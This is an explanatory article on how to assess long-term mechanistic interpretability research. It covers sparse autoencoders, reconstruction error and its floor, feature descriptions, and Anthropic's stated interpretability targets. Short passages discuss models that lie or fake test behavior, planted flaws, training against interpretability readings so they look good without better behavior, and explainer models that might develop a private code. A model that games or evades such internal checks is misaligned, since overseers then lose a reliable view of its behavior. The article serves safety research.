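# How to tell whether a long-term mechanistic interpretability program is paying off

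## What the program promised and what would count as a payoff

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior through its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to answer a question. Researchers in this field try to recover those rules, which nobody can read directly off the model's billions of weights.

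Chris Olah began one of the first systematic mechanistic interpretability programs at Google, then continued it at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which he co-founded and which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and some startups, nonprofits and academic groups also work on interpretability. The larger programs have run for years on the expectation that understanding networks from the inside will make AI systems safer.

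### A sentence passing through a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and "Austin" should score high. But nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin or had memorized the question and its answer.

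Researchers look for features in language models because most single neurons turned out to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its value is one number in an activation. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. Studying single neurons worked fairly well in image models, where researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and a car neuron that drew on the wheel neurons.

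The standard explanation for why single neurons respond to several features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activations are points in a plane, and the network needs to represent three features: Dallas, Texas and capital. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart. When only Texas is active, at strength 1, a readout along the Texas direction gives 1 and a readout along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. When Dallas and Texas are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. When all three are active at that strength, they cancel and every readout is 0. So the arrangement works only if few features are active at once, and it makes each neuron respond to more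 than one feature. Researchers still dispute how well the hypothesis fits real language models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units chosen from a large dictionary. For an activation x, the SAE computes a strength fᵢ for every unit i in the dictionary, zero for nearly all of them. It multiplies each strength by that unit's own direction, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation x̂. In a common form, training minimizes

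```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers hope that a handful of units will be active at the Dallas token and that one of them will respond to Dallas and little else. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a person, or more often another language model, names each unit afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

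With this method Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so these features would cover about 3 percent of them at best. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence that the feature affects the model's output than a correlation with bridge-related text.

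A circuit is a set of connected internal components said to carry out a particular behavior. In the Dallas example, one circuit leads from the Dallas feature to the Texas feature, and another leads from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Researchers can test this account by suppressing the Texas feature, which should make "Austin" less likely if the account is right but make little difference if the network memorized the answer whole. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed explanation matches what the network actually computes, as measured by interventions like this one. At the time of the essay, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

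### The original aim

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the most ambitious version of the goal as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to write out an algorithm. Anthropic's goal was close to this. According to Lindsey (2026), its interpretability team historically worked toward fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. That post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, also announces a turn toward nearer-term safety work. "Ambitious program" is the usual shorthand for research that aims at a near-complete account of how a network works.

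*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why safety might need something so complete. People want to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Such a claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any that the developers tried, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance over a known distribution of inputs. Nobody can test every input, but someone with a complete list of a model's features could perhaps go through it and so cover everything the model does "in some sense". Olah calls this direction a "north star", but describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. It would require solving both superposition and the problem of scaling the analysis to large models.

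Olah also argues for building up from small parts rather than searching directly for the answer to a safety question. Suppose a researcher looks for where an image model detects dogs' heads by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The probe will succeed in a layer that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but no dog-head detector yet, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well. The researcher may mistake this correlate for the detector. A probe for deception could likewise pick up something that merely accompanied deception in the examples. This is a good argument against trusting top-down results too quickly, but it gives no reason to think that the bottom-up account can ever be finished, and Olah does not say that it does.

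### Targets with dates

In the April 2025 essay, Amodei described the long-run goal as an "MRI for AI", a "brain scan" of a state-of-the-art model that would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses that let users get around safeguards (jailbreaks), and gaps in the model's abilities. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic decides on deploying its most capable models. The essay also mentions blocking jailbreaks systematically, finding out what dangerous knowledge a model has, and bounding its errors well enough for uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explained.

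The essay contains a forecast and a company goal, each with a date. Amodei would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI "within 5-10 years", which means between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal is to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The two descriptions are nearly the same, yet the goal falls at least three years before the forecast. Anthropic most likely chose the earlier date because it would need interpretability by then. Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how such systems work. If so, missing the 2027 goal would count against the company's plan but leave the forecast open.

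The 2027 goal is also hard to score. Amodei puts no number on "reliably" or "most". Calculating the share of a model's problems that investigators found requires knowing the total, which nobody knows for a real model because investigators can't count the problems they missed. The share can be calculated only when someone has planted the problems and knows how many there are.

Anthropic later set a narrower target with an exact deadline. It appeared in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic (2026) promises to try not to weaken merely because the company cannot carry them out. The goal, dated February 19, 2026 and due on October 1, concerned alignment assessments, in which Anthropic examines a model's behavior and tendencies around the time of its release. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would aim to use interpretability so that it "produces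 meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Behavioral methods look only at what a model writes and does. Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of the goal but moderate confidence in this part, partly because applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its release.

On October 19 Anthropic retired the whole goal while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appears in all recent system cards, the documents developers publish about testing new models. It also reported that it had red-teamed its alignment arguments, or deliberately tried to break them, less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic did not include a measure of how much interpretability added to the behavioral tests,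 which was the point of the target. Amodei still holds the underlying view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists how well developers can look inside a model among the things that decide whether they lose control of it.

### Three kinds of payoff

People who disagree about whether interpretability is working often have different payoffs in mind. It could produce scientific knowledge about how networks compute, tools that help people do safety work now, or evidence strong enough to certify a model, which means supporting the claim that it has no dangerous flaw of a particular kind. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) separate scientific from engineering goals in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Useful tools and certification are both engineering goals, but they differ enough that they should be assessed separately.

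An interpretability program can advance science without making models safer. Finding that a model passes through Texas on the way to Austin shows something about how it reasons, but it doesn't help anyone catch a model that lies. Amodei acknowledges this gap between theory and practical value, asking "So what?" of a hypothetical future in which researchers know every concept and circuit in a model. Olah thinks the structure inside networks would deserve study even if safety concerns were less pressing. Someone who agrees could call a program a success on its discoveries alone, but a laboratory that funds the work as safety research has also promised safety benefits.

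A tool has a lower bar in one respect, because it does not have to explain anything. If a method that reads activations flags dishonest answers more often than a careful reading of the output does, it is worth having even if no one knows what the activations mean. This is the reasoning behind the pragmatic approach, which judges any method by its results on safety-relevant tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for this approach partly from work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. In that work, simple steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) was more effective than more complex methods. A result like that is a payoff for looking inside models, but it gives little support to the claim that one must first decompose them completely.

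Certification is a different kind of task because investigators would have to show that a model has no flaws left to find. For that, they need to know what their methods overlook. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools, but they only had to find one flaw. A catalogue covering 3 percent of a model's concepts could be very useful for that kind of search, but it would not justify concluding that a model has no flaws.

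An early experiment at Anthropic illustrates the difference on a small scale. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and colleagues describe applying SAE-style methods to tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. They had expected these networks to be easier to interpret than language models, but they turned out to be harder. The extracted features often made sense, each matching a particular way of drawing a digit, but the researchers found no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" and not just clusters of similar images. They had hoped that the reconstruction error would stop falling steeply at some dictionary size, which would have suggested that they had found the right number of features, but they saw no such bend. They reported that their later work also produced interpretable features without clear evidence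 that these were the true ones or all of them.

In practice, the standard for certification is less strict than Olah's "never". Anthropic argues that its models are safe through a chain of graded claims. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that the company designed to produce misalignment, an examination of the actual training, and the alignment assessment, which is where interpretability is used. Interpretability could therefore contribute to a safety case without a complete account of the network, by making one claim somewhat more probable. How much it contributes depends on how often the methods would have found a problem if there had been one, and that rate is hard to determine.

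### Why long-term work is hard to judge

A program that expects its main return in five or ten years needs intermediate measures, and relying on any of them assumes that improving on it brings the program closer to its goal. For SAEs, that assumption was doubtful from early on. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) of how poorly SAEs reconstruct activations, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that researchers "just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that SAEs could still be useful. A program could improve on such a measure for years whether or not it was getting closer to its goal.

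Optimization makes this worse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, researchers favor sparsity because explanations with few active parts tend to be easier to understand, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this connection breaks down when researchers optimize for sparsity directly.

In the Dallas example, suppose the network represents Dallas and Texas along two directions at right angles, and both are active at strength 1 whenever the text mentions Dallas. An SAE with one unit for each concept incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE that replaces the Dallas unit with a merged Dallas-and-Texas unit can reconstruct exactly the same activation with that unit alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward the merged unit. The sparsity score improves and the reconstruction error does not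 change, but the separate Texas unit is now inactive on a sentence where the network is using the Texas direction. Anyone relying on that unit to detect when the network uses Texas would miss this case.

The law applies to the models as well as to the research. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training so they can check the result. If developers train a model until its internal readings look good, the readings may improve without any improvement in behavior, so a detector that worked in research can lose its value when a company uses it this way. Amodei therefore advises against training production models on interpretability outputs, and even against consulting them too often during a training run, since each consultation leaks a little of the test into the training.

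Some researchers doubt that intermediate targets suit this kind of work. Olah expects people who follow their curiosity and taste to learn more, at this stage, than people who reason backward from safety goals, and many scientific discoveries have had uses that nobody could have predicted. But the same argument could be used indefinitely to defend a program that will never deliver anything. Relying on it is especially risky in this field, because Amodei's case for funding the work is that interpretability has to mature before AI systems become too powerful to deploy without it. A discovery that comes after that point would be too late for the purpose the laboratories funded.

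## Reconstruction error and the unexplained remainder

The usual intermediate measure for an SAE is its reconstruction error, which takes little compute to calculate on a model of any size. It also seems to track progress toward a complete account of the network, because an SAE with no error would leave nothing out.

### From an activation to a score

Researchers run the model on fresh text, record the activation x at one layer for each token, and pass it to the SAE. Its encoder computes the strengths f, and its decoder computes the rebuilt activation x̂:

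```
f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec holds one unit's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest, and in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps any strength above a threshold learned for that unit. L0 is the average number of nonzero strengths per token. An SAE with a million units and an L0 of 60 uses about 60 of them, on average, to describe each activation.

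The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation μ:

```
FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − μ‖²
```

Both sums are over all tokens in the sample. If the average squared distance is 50 between the activations and μ, and 10 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVU is 10/50 = 0.2. Many papers report this as an explained variance of 0.8.

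An FVU figure means little without the corresponding L0. A dictionary that gives each neuron its own units can get a perfect FVU, but it is as hard to read as the neurons themselves. Researchers therefore compare SAEs at equal L0.

Reconstruction scores also depend on which tokens are included. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, the first token of a sequence has an activation about 55 times as long as an ordinary one, so its squared length is about 3,000 times as large. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first token would supply about three quarters of the total squared length, and an SAE could score well by reconstructing that token and little else. The Goodfire experiments leave the first token out of training and measure it separately.

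### Putting the rebuilt activation back

FVU weights errors in all directions equally, whether or not the network uses those directions. A second test therefore measures how the errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers replace x with x̂ at each token in the chosen layer and let the remaining layers run. They then measure how much the substitution raises the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

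The two tests can give conflicting results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both for a large set of SAEs. Larger dictionaries are supposed to be better, but on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, dictionaries of 65,000 units preserved the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000 at the same L0. One suggested explanation is that the extra units split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces.

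Papers often convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered":

```
loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig)
```

L_orig is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the rebuilt activations, and L_zero is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros (zero ablation). Suppose these are 2.0, 2.1 and 13. The SAE then recovers (13 − 2.1)/(13 − 2.0), or 99 percent, of the loss. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would still recover 91 percent. The scores are high because setting every activation to zero halfway through a model practically destroys it, which makes the denominator large.

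Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, raised this objection in a 2024 discussion. He wrote that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, although it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. Arthur Conmy, whose own paper had used the measure, conceded that zero ablation is not a great baseline and said the paper kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero does less damage and so gives a lower score. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports loss recovered against both baselines, but *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, still uses zero ablation.

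Similar-looking scores can also have different formulas. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, uses 2 − L_SAE/L_orig and warns readers not to compare the result with the usual loss-recovered score. The SAE that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would score 50 percent by this formula.

Lucius Bushnaq and Gao both preferred to convert the loss into effective compute. The idea is to find how much training compute C′ would produce an ordinary model with a loss of L_SAE, and to divide it by the compute C that went into the original model. If loss falls with compute as L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, then

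```
C′/C = ((L_SAE − E) / (L_orig − E))^(−1/α)
```

With illustrative values of E = 1.7 and α = 0.15, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 gives (0.4/0.3)^(−6.67), or about 0.15. So the SAE that recovered 99 percent of the loss leaves a model about as good as one trained with 15 percent of the compute. The two percentages differ so much because of the shape of the curve, on which lowering the loss by the last 0.1 takes a great deal of compute.

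The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4. When researchers insert the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the loss matches that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) recounts. Bushnaq called this the best result known in 2024 and guessed that most SAEs would come out between 1 and 10 percent, or worse. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit from feature to feature requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors may add up.

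Conmy objected that effective compute takes a lot of resources to calculate, since it requires the losses of a series of smaller models, and called it a useful alternative to loss recovered but not a replacement. It also doesn't measure the share of a model's features that an SAE has found. Bushnaq pointed out that an SAE might capture only half or a tenth of them and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit, because a few common features could account for most of the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

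### Two kinds of dark matter

In July 2024, Chris Olah used the phrase "dark matter" for features too rare to find. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features, including some for neighborhoods in San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training data. He compared an SAE to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and said that much of the sky may stay dark however good the telescope gets. He left open whether SAEs could become efficient enough to change this.

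In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) gave "dark matter" a measurable definition, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, and did most of their detailed analysis on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through it and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

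An activation x can be used to predict roughly how badly an SAE will reconstruct it, without running the SAE. At layer 20, a linear prediction a·x, where a is a single fitted direction, accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the variation in the squared length of the error, ‖x − x̂‖².

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits an SAE's error vector, x − x̂, into two parts, where x is the model's activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The linear error is b·x, where b is a matrix fitted so that b·x predicts the error vector. The nonlinear error is the remainder. At layer 20, the linear error accounted for 30 to 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and for about half in a typical case.

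The Dallas example shows why the distinction could matter. Suppose the SAE has no unit for Texas, and the Texas direction is at right angles to every direction it has learned. Its error on each sentence about Texas is then the Texas part of the activation. A fixed matrix can extract that part, so the missing feature produces linear error. But if the SAE has a Texas unit and gives it the wrong strength, or activates the wrong unit, the error depends on the encoder's thresholds, and a fixed matrix usually can't predict it.

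Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of about 16,000 to 1 million units, all with an L0 near 60, to see which part of the error a larger dictionary would reduce. Only the linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the linear part, which they call "absent features", contains features that the smaller SAEs hadn't learned yet.

They then fitted a curve to the total FVU as a function of the number of units W, and a flat line to the nonlinear part. In the published version, Engels and colleagues give these as

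```
FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)
nonlinear FVU = 0.122
```

The second term of the curve is the absent features. The difference between the two constants, 0.064, is linear error that would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. The fit gives the following breakdown:

| Units (W) | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.26 |
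| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.20 |

The first tenfold increase in width lowers the FVU by about 0.036 and the second by about 0.018. Reaching an FVU of 0.19 would take roughly 850 million units, and the curve stays above 0.186 at any width. The row for 10 million units is already an extrapolation, since the largest SAE in the comparison had about 1 million.

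Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted the error of a much larger SAE well. A token that is hard to reconstruct for an SAE with 16,000 units is usually still hard for one with a million. This makes it less likely that the remaining error is an accident of one training run, and suggests that the contexts SAEs explain worst will stay poorly explained as the dictionaries grow.

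### How firm is the floor?

There is decent evidence that linear and nonlinear error differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for linear error. Its units scored about 5 percentage points lower on a test in which a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. These results fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

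They also checked the split on artificial data. They treated an SAE's output as real activations, added known amounts of noise, and used their regressions to estimate those amounts. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with noise added to the activations and at 0.90 with noise added to the reconstructions. But when they built the artificial activations from random directions, the method produced a curve of the wrong shape even without noise. So the split depends on real activations resembling the output of an SAE, which nobody has established.

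When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the error they added. They therefore could not dismiss the nonlinear half as noise that the network ignores.

Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. Searching for better feature strengths for each activation, with the dictionary held fixed, lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on the components just before the layer explained 6 to 10 percent of the total error. Raising L0 lowers the nonlinear error but makes the description of each token longer. Nonlinear error stayed closest to constant across dictionary sizes in the middle layers. At some other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

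A floor also appeared in OpenAI's work on GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, fits the normalized squared error of the best SAE for a given budget as

```
error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)
```

where C is the compute spent on training the SAE, as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. With C = 0.00001 the error is about 0.24. If the curve held that far, an SAE that used as much compute as GPT-4's entire pretraining would still have an error of about 0.15. Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant comes from parts of the activations with a denser structure than a few features can describe, such as random noise.

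If part of the error floor is noise, that part may not matter for understanding the network. But the network may also store information in forms that single directions describe badly. For instance, Engels and other researchers found features laid out in circles in two language models, and an SAE needs many separate units to cover a circle. The size of the floor alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

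More recent dictionaries also have reconstruction errors well above zero. The full-precision SAE in the Goodfire experiments, with 32,768 units and about 100 active per token on Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model, has an explained variance of 0.815, or an FVU of 0.185. This looks better than the Gemma 9B figures, but the model is smaller and the SAE may use more units per token, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the error of such methods as significant, with "no signs of going away". According to a footnote, larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in the error, which suggests that the error is not only interference between overlapping features. This is consistent with the absent-features part of the breakdown.

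### What a lower error tells anyone

In the same post, the DeepMind team questions whether the score was worth pursuing. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved loss recovered at a given sparsity, but it could not tell what the improvement meant. It asks "What error do we need" and how to convert that error into knowledge of what SAEs can do. Nobody can say what an SAE with an FVU of 0.20 makes possible that one with 0.22 does not. The team reports learning far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mixed.

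Google DeepMind objects that reconstruction error is hard to interpret. A more serious problem is that it can be lower for the wrong dictionary. Suppose two features, A and B, are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when active. Both are active on 80 percent of tokens, only A on 10 percent, and only B on the other 10 percent. An SAE has two units but can use only one per token. If its units are exactly A and B, it misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.8. If a merged unit pointing halfway between A and B replaces the B unit, the SAE reconstructs the joint tokens and the A-only tokens perfectly and loses half the squared length of the B-only tokens. Its average squared error is then 0.05, one sixteenth as large, even though it no longer has a unit for B.

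The same thing happens in simulations with 50 true features, about 11 of which are active at a time. An SAE restricted to one active unit reconstructs the data better than a dictionary of the true features under the same restriction, even though the SAE's units bear almost no relation to those features. When L0, the number of active units, is set to 11, the trained SAE finds all 50 features exactly. So the problem arises when researchers set L0 too low, and it would be manageable if they knew the right value. They don't know it for a real language model, and they can't identify it from the error curve, because error keeps falling as L0 rises.

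Even with suitable settings, SAEs with similar error scores can learn very different dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but one recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three between 7 and 9 percent. The SAEs mostly found the features that were active most often, because these contribute most to the score.

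*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a two-dimensional example to prove that reconstructions with equal error can preserve different information. Suppose one number in the activation encodes whether a statement is false and the other encodes whether it is in French. One reconstruction gets the first number wrong by 0.5 and the second exactly right, and another does the reverse. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and the same L0, but a linear probe for falsehood works as before only on the reconstruction that gets the first number right. When an SAE can't reconstruct everything, FVU doesn't show which information the error affects.

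To find out how much this matters in practice, Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs with 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair was trained as usual, and the other had an extra penalty for damaging the predictions of linear probes. In three pairs, the penalty reduced this damage by 10.6 to 11.4 percent, while the reconstruction error changed by less than a third of a percent. Between 67 and 69 percent of randomly chosen prediction targets did clearly better, and 9 to 10 percent did clearly worse. The modified SAEs also did slightly worse when inserted into the model for a task that involves choosing the right name to complete a sentence. These are moderate effects in a small, old model. They show that SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error can differ in how well they preserve probe predictions, but an 11 percent difference is much smaller than the complete reversal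 in the two-dimensional proof.

### Would near-zero error settle it?

In all these cases, the SAE leaves a substantial part of the activation unexplained. Reconstruction error would be much more informative near zero. If x̂ were practically identical to x on every token, any probe that works on x would also work on x̂, and so would the rest of the network. Everything the later layers use would have to pass through the listed units. With only a few dozen units active per token, that would be strong evidence that the list is complete in the sense that certification needs. The DeepMind post says a perfect approximation "would be fantastic" but calls it highly unrealistic.

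Zero reconstruction error would still leave open whether the units are the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many different SAEs can have zero error on the same data, if the data are simple enough. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one direction v. A single unit along v reconstructs every activation perfectly. So do two units that point 60 degrees to either side of v and are always active together, because their components perpendicular to v cancel. Switching off one of these two units to test what it does would create an error as large as the activation itself. With units at 89 degrees from v, the error would be about 29 times as large.

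That proof uses one-dimensional data, and real activations have many dimensions, but the ambiguity is more general. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs cases in which two encoders share a dictionary and satisfy the same error bound but activate different units, and notes that this kind of problem is well known in the mathematics of sparse codes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes a related point about linear autoencoders without a sparsity limit. Rotating all their units together leaves the reconstruction unchanged but may spread a concept from one unit over several. A sparsity limit rules out many of these rotations, so a low error at a low L0 is better evidence about the units than a low error alone.

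FVU is also a poor measure of completeness for rare features, because it averages over tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token, missing it entirely adds only 0.0000001 to an SAE's FVU. An SAE with an FVU of 0.001, about a two-hundredth of the current level, could still leave out ten thousand such features. Olah's dark matter consists of features like these, and a tendency to deceive that appears only in unusual situations might also consist of them.

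Average explained variance can hide a failure, as it did in the Goodfire experiments. Storing some of the training algorithm's running totals in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered explained variance only from 0.815 to 0.806, but it made the error about 23 times as large on the unusually large activations at the start of a sequence, which the researchers had kept out of training. chanind-goodfire recommends checking rare inputs as well as the average whenever the training method changes. For a claim that a dictionary is complete, the check on rare inputs would matter more than the average, and it would have to include the kinds of input where the dangerous behavior might occur.

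## Whether the extracted units are the right ones

A count of extracted features means little unless the features are the right things to count. Suppose researchers understand a model's unit for Texas but not its unit for Oregon. They have explained 50 percent of the two units. A larger dictionary might split the Texas unit into nine, for its cities, history and so on, and leave the Oregon unit whole. The share explained would then rise to 90 percent, although nobody has learned anything about Oregon. Amodei's estimate that Anthropic had found about 3 percent of a model's concepts has the same weakness, since both the number found and the total depend on how finely researchers divide the concepts.

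### Scoring a description

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard automated test of a unit. One language model receives texts that activate the unit and the unit's activation strength at each token, and writes a short description such as "cities in Texas". A second model receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the activation strength at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 if the description doesn't help the second model predict them. Predictions that are all half the true strengths still score 1, because correlation ignores scale.

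Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use detection instead. A judge model reads the description and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the unit. This is easy when the non-activating passages are random. If a unit responds only to Dallas but its description is "cities in Texas", the judge will rarely make a mistake, because few random passages mention any city in Texas. Passages about Houston and Austin would show that the description is too broad.

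A description can also predict when a unit activates without showing what the unit does. In an experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers used 10 groups of three to five features with similar standard descriptions. In each group, only one feature changes the model's answer when suppressed. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features look as if they could be about blue, but a closer look shows that one of them is not specific to blue.

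### Replacing activations with descriptions

Leo Gao has proposed a much stricter test. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Gao suggested judging SAEs on explainability as well as reconstruction, by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each unit activates. Gao's later essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes how to check such explanations. Researchers simulate the activations from the explanations alone, put them into the model in place of the real ones, and measure how much its performance falls. For an SAE, the substituted activation would be

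```
x̃ = W_dec s + b_dec
```

where s contains the simulated strengths of all the units and W_dec and b_dec are the SAE's own decoder. If the loss barely rises, the descriptions contain nearly everything about these activations that the model needs.

Small errors that hardly affect the usual scores become serious here, because they all enter the model together. Suppose an SAE has a million units, with about 60 active on each token, and the simulator wrongly activates each unit on one in 10,000 of the tokens where it should be inactive. That error rate looks excellent for any single unit, but the average token then gets about 100 false units alongside its 60 real ones.

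Gao reports that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give "precisely zero" for every existing technique, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as a reason for optimism about feedback, because the field is far from running out of tests and can adopt stricter ones as it improves. That is a reasonable research strategy, but a program halfway to its goal and one that has made no progress could both score zero on the strongest metrics, so anyone judging the program still depends on the weaker ones.

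Anthropic has trained a system on a related objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one model turns an activation into a written explanation and another rebuilds the activation from that text. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. The method uses no dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose a unit. However, the training doesn't directly reward true or readable explanations, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers found that the explanations did become more informative over training in three Claude models, and they used other methods to check individual findings.

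### Scores on networks that learned nothing

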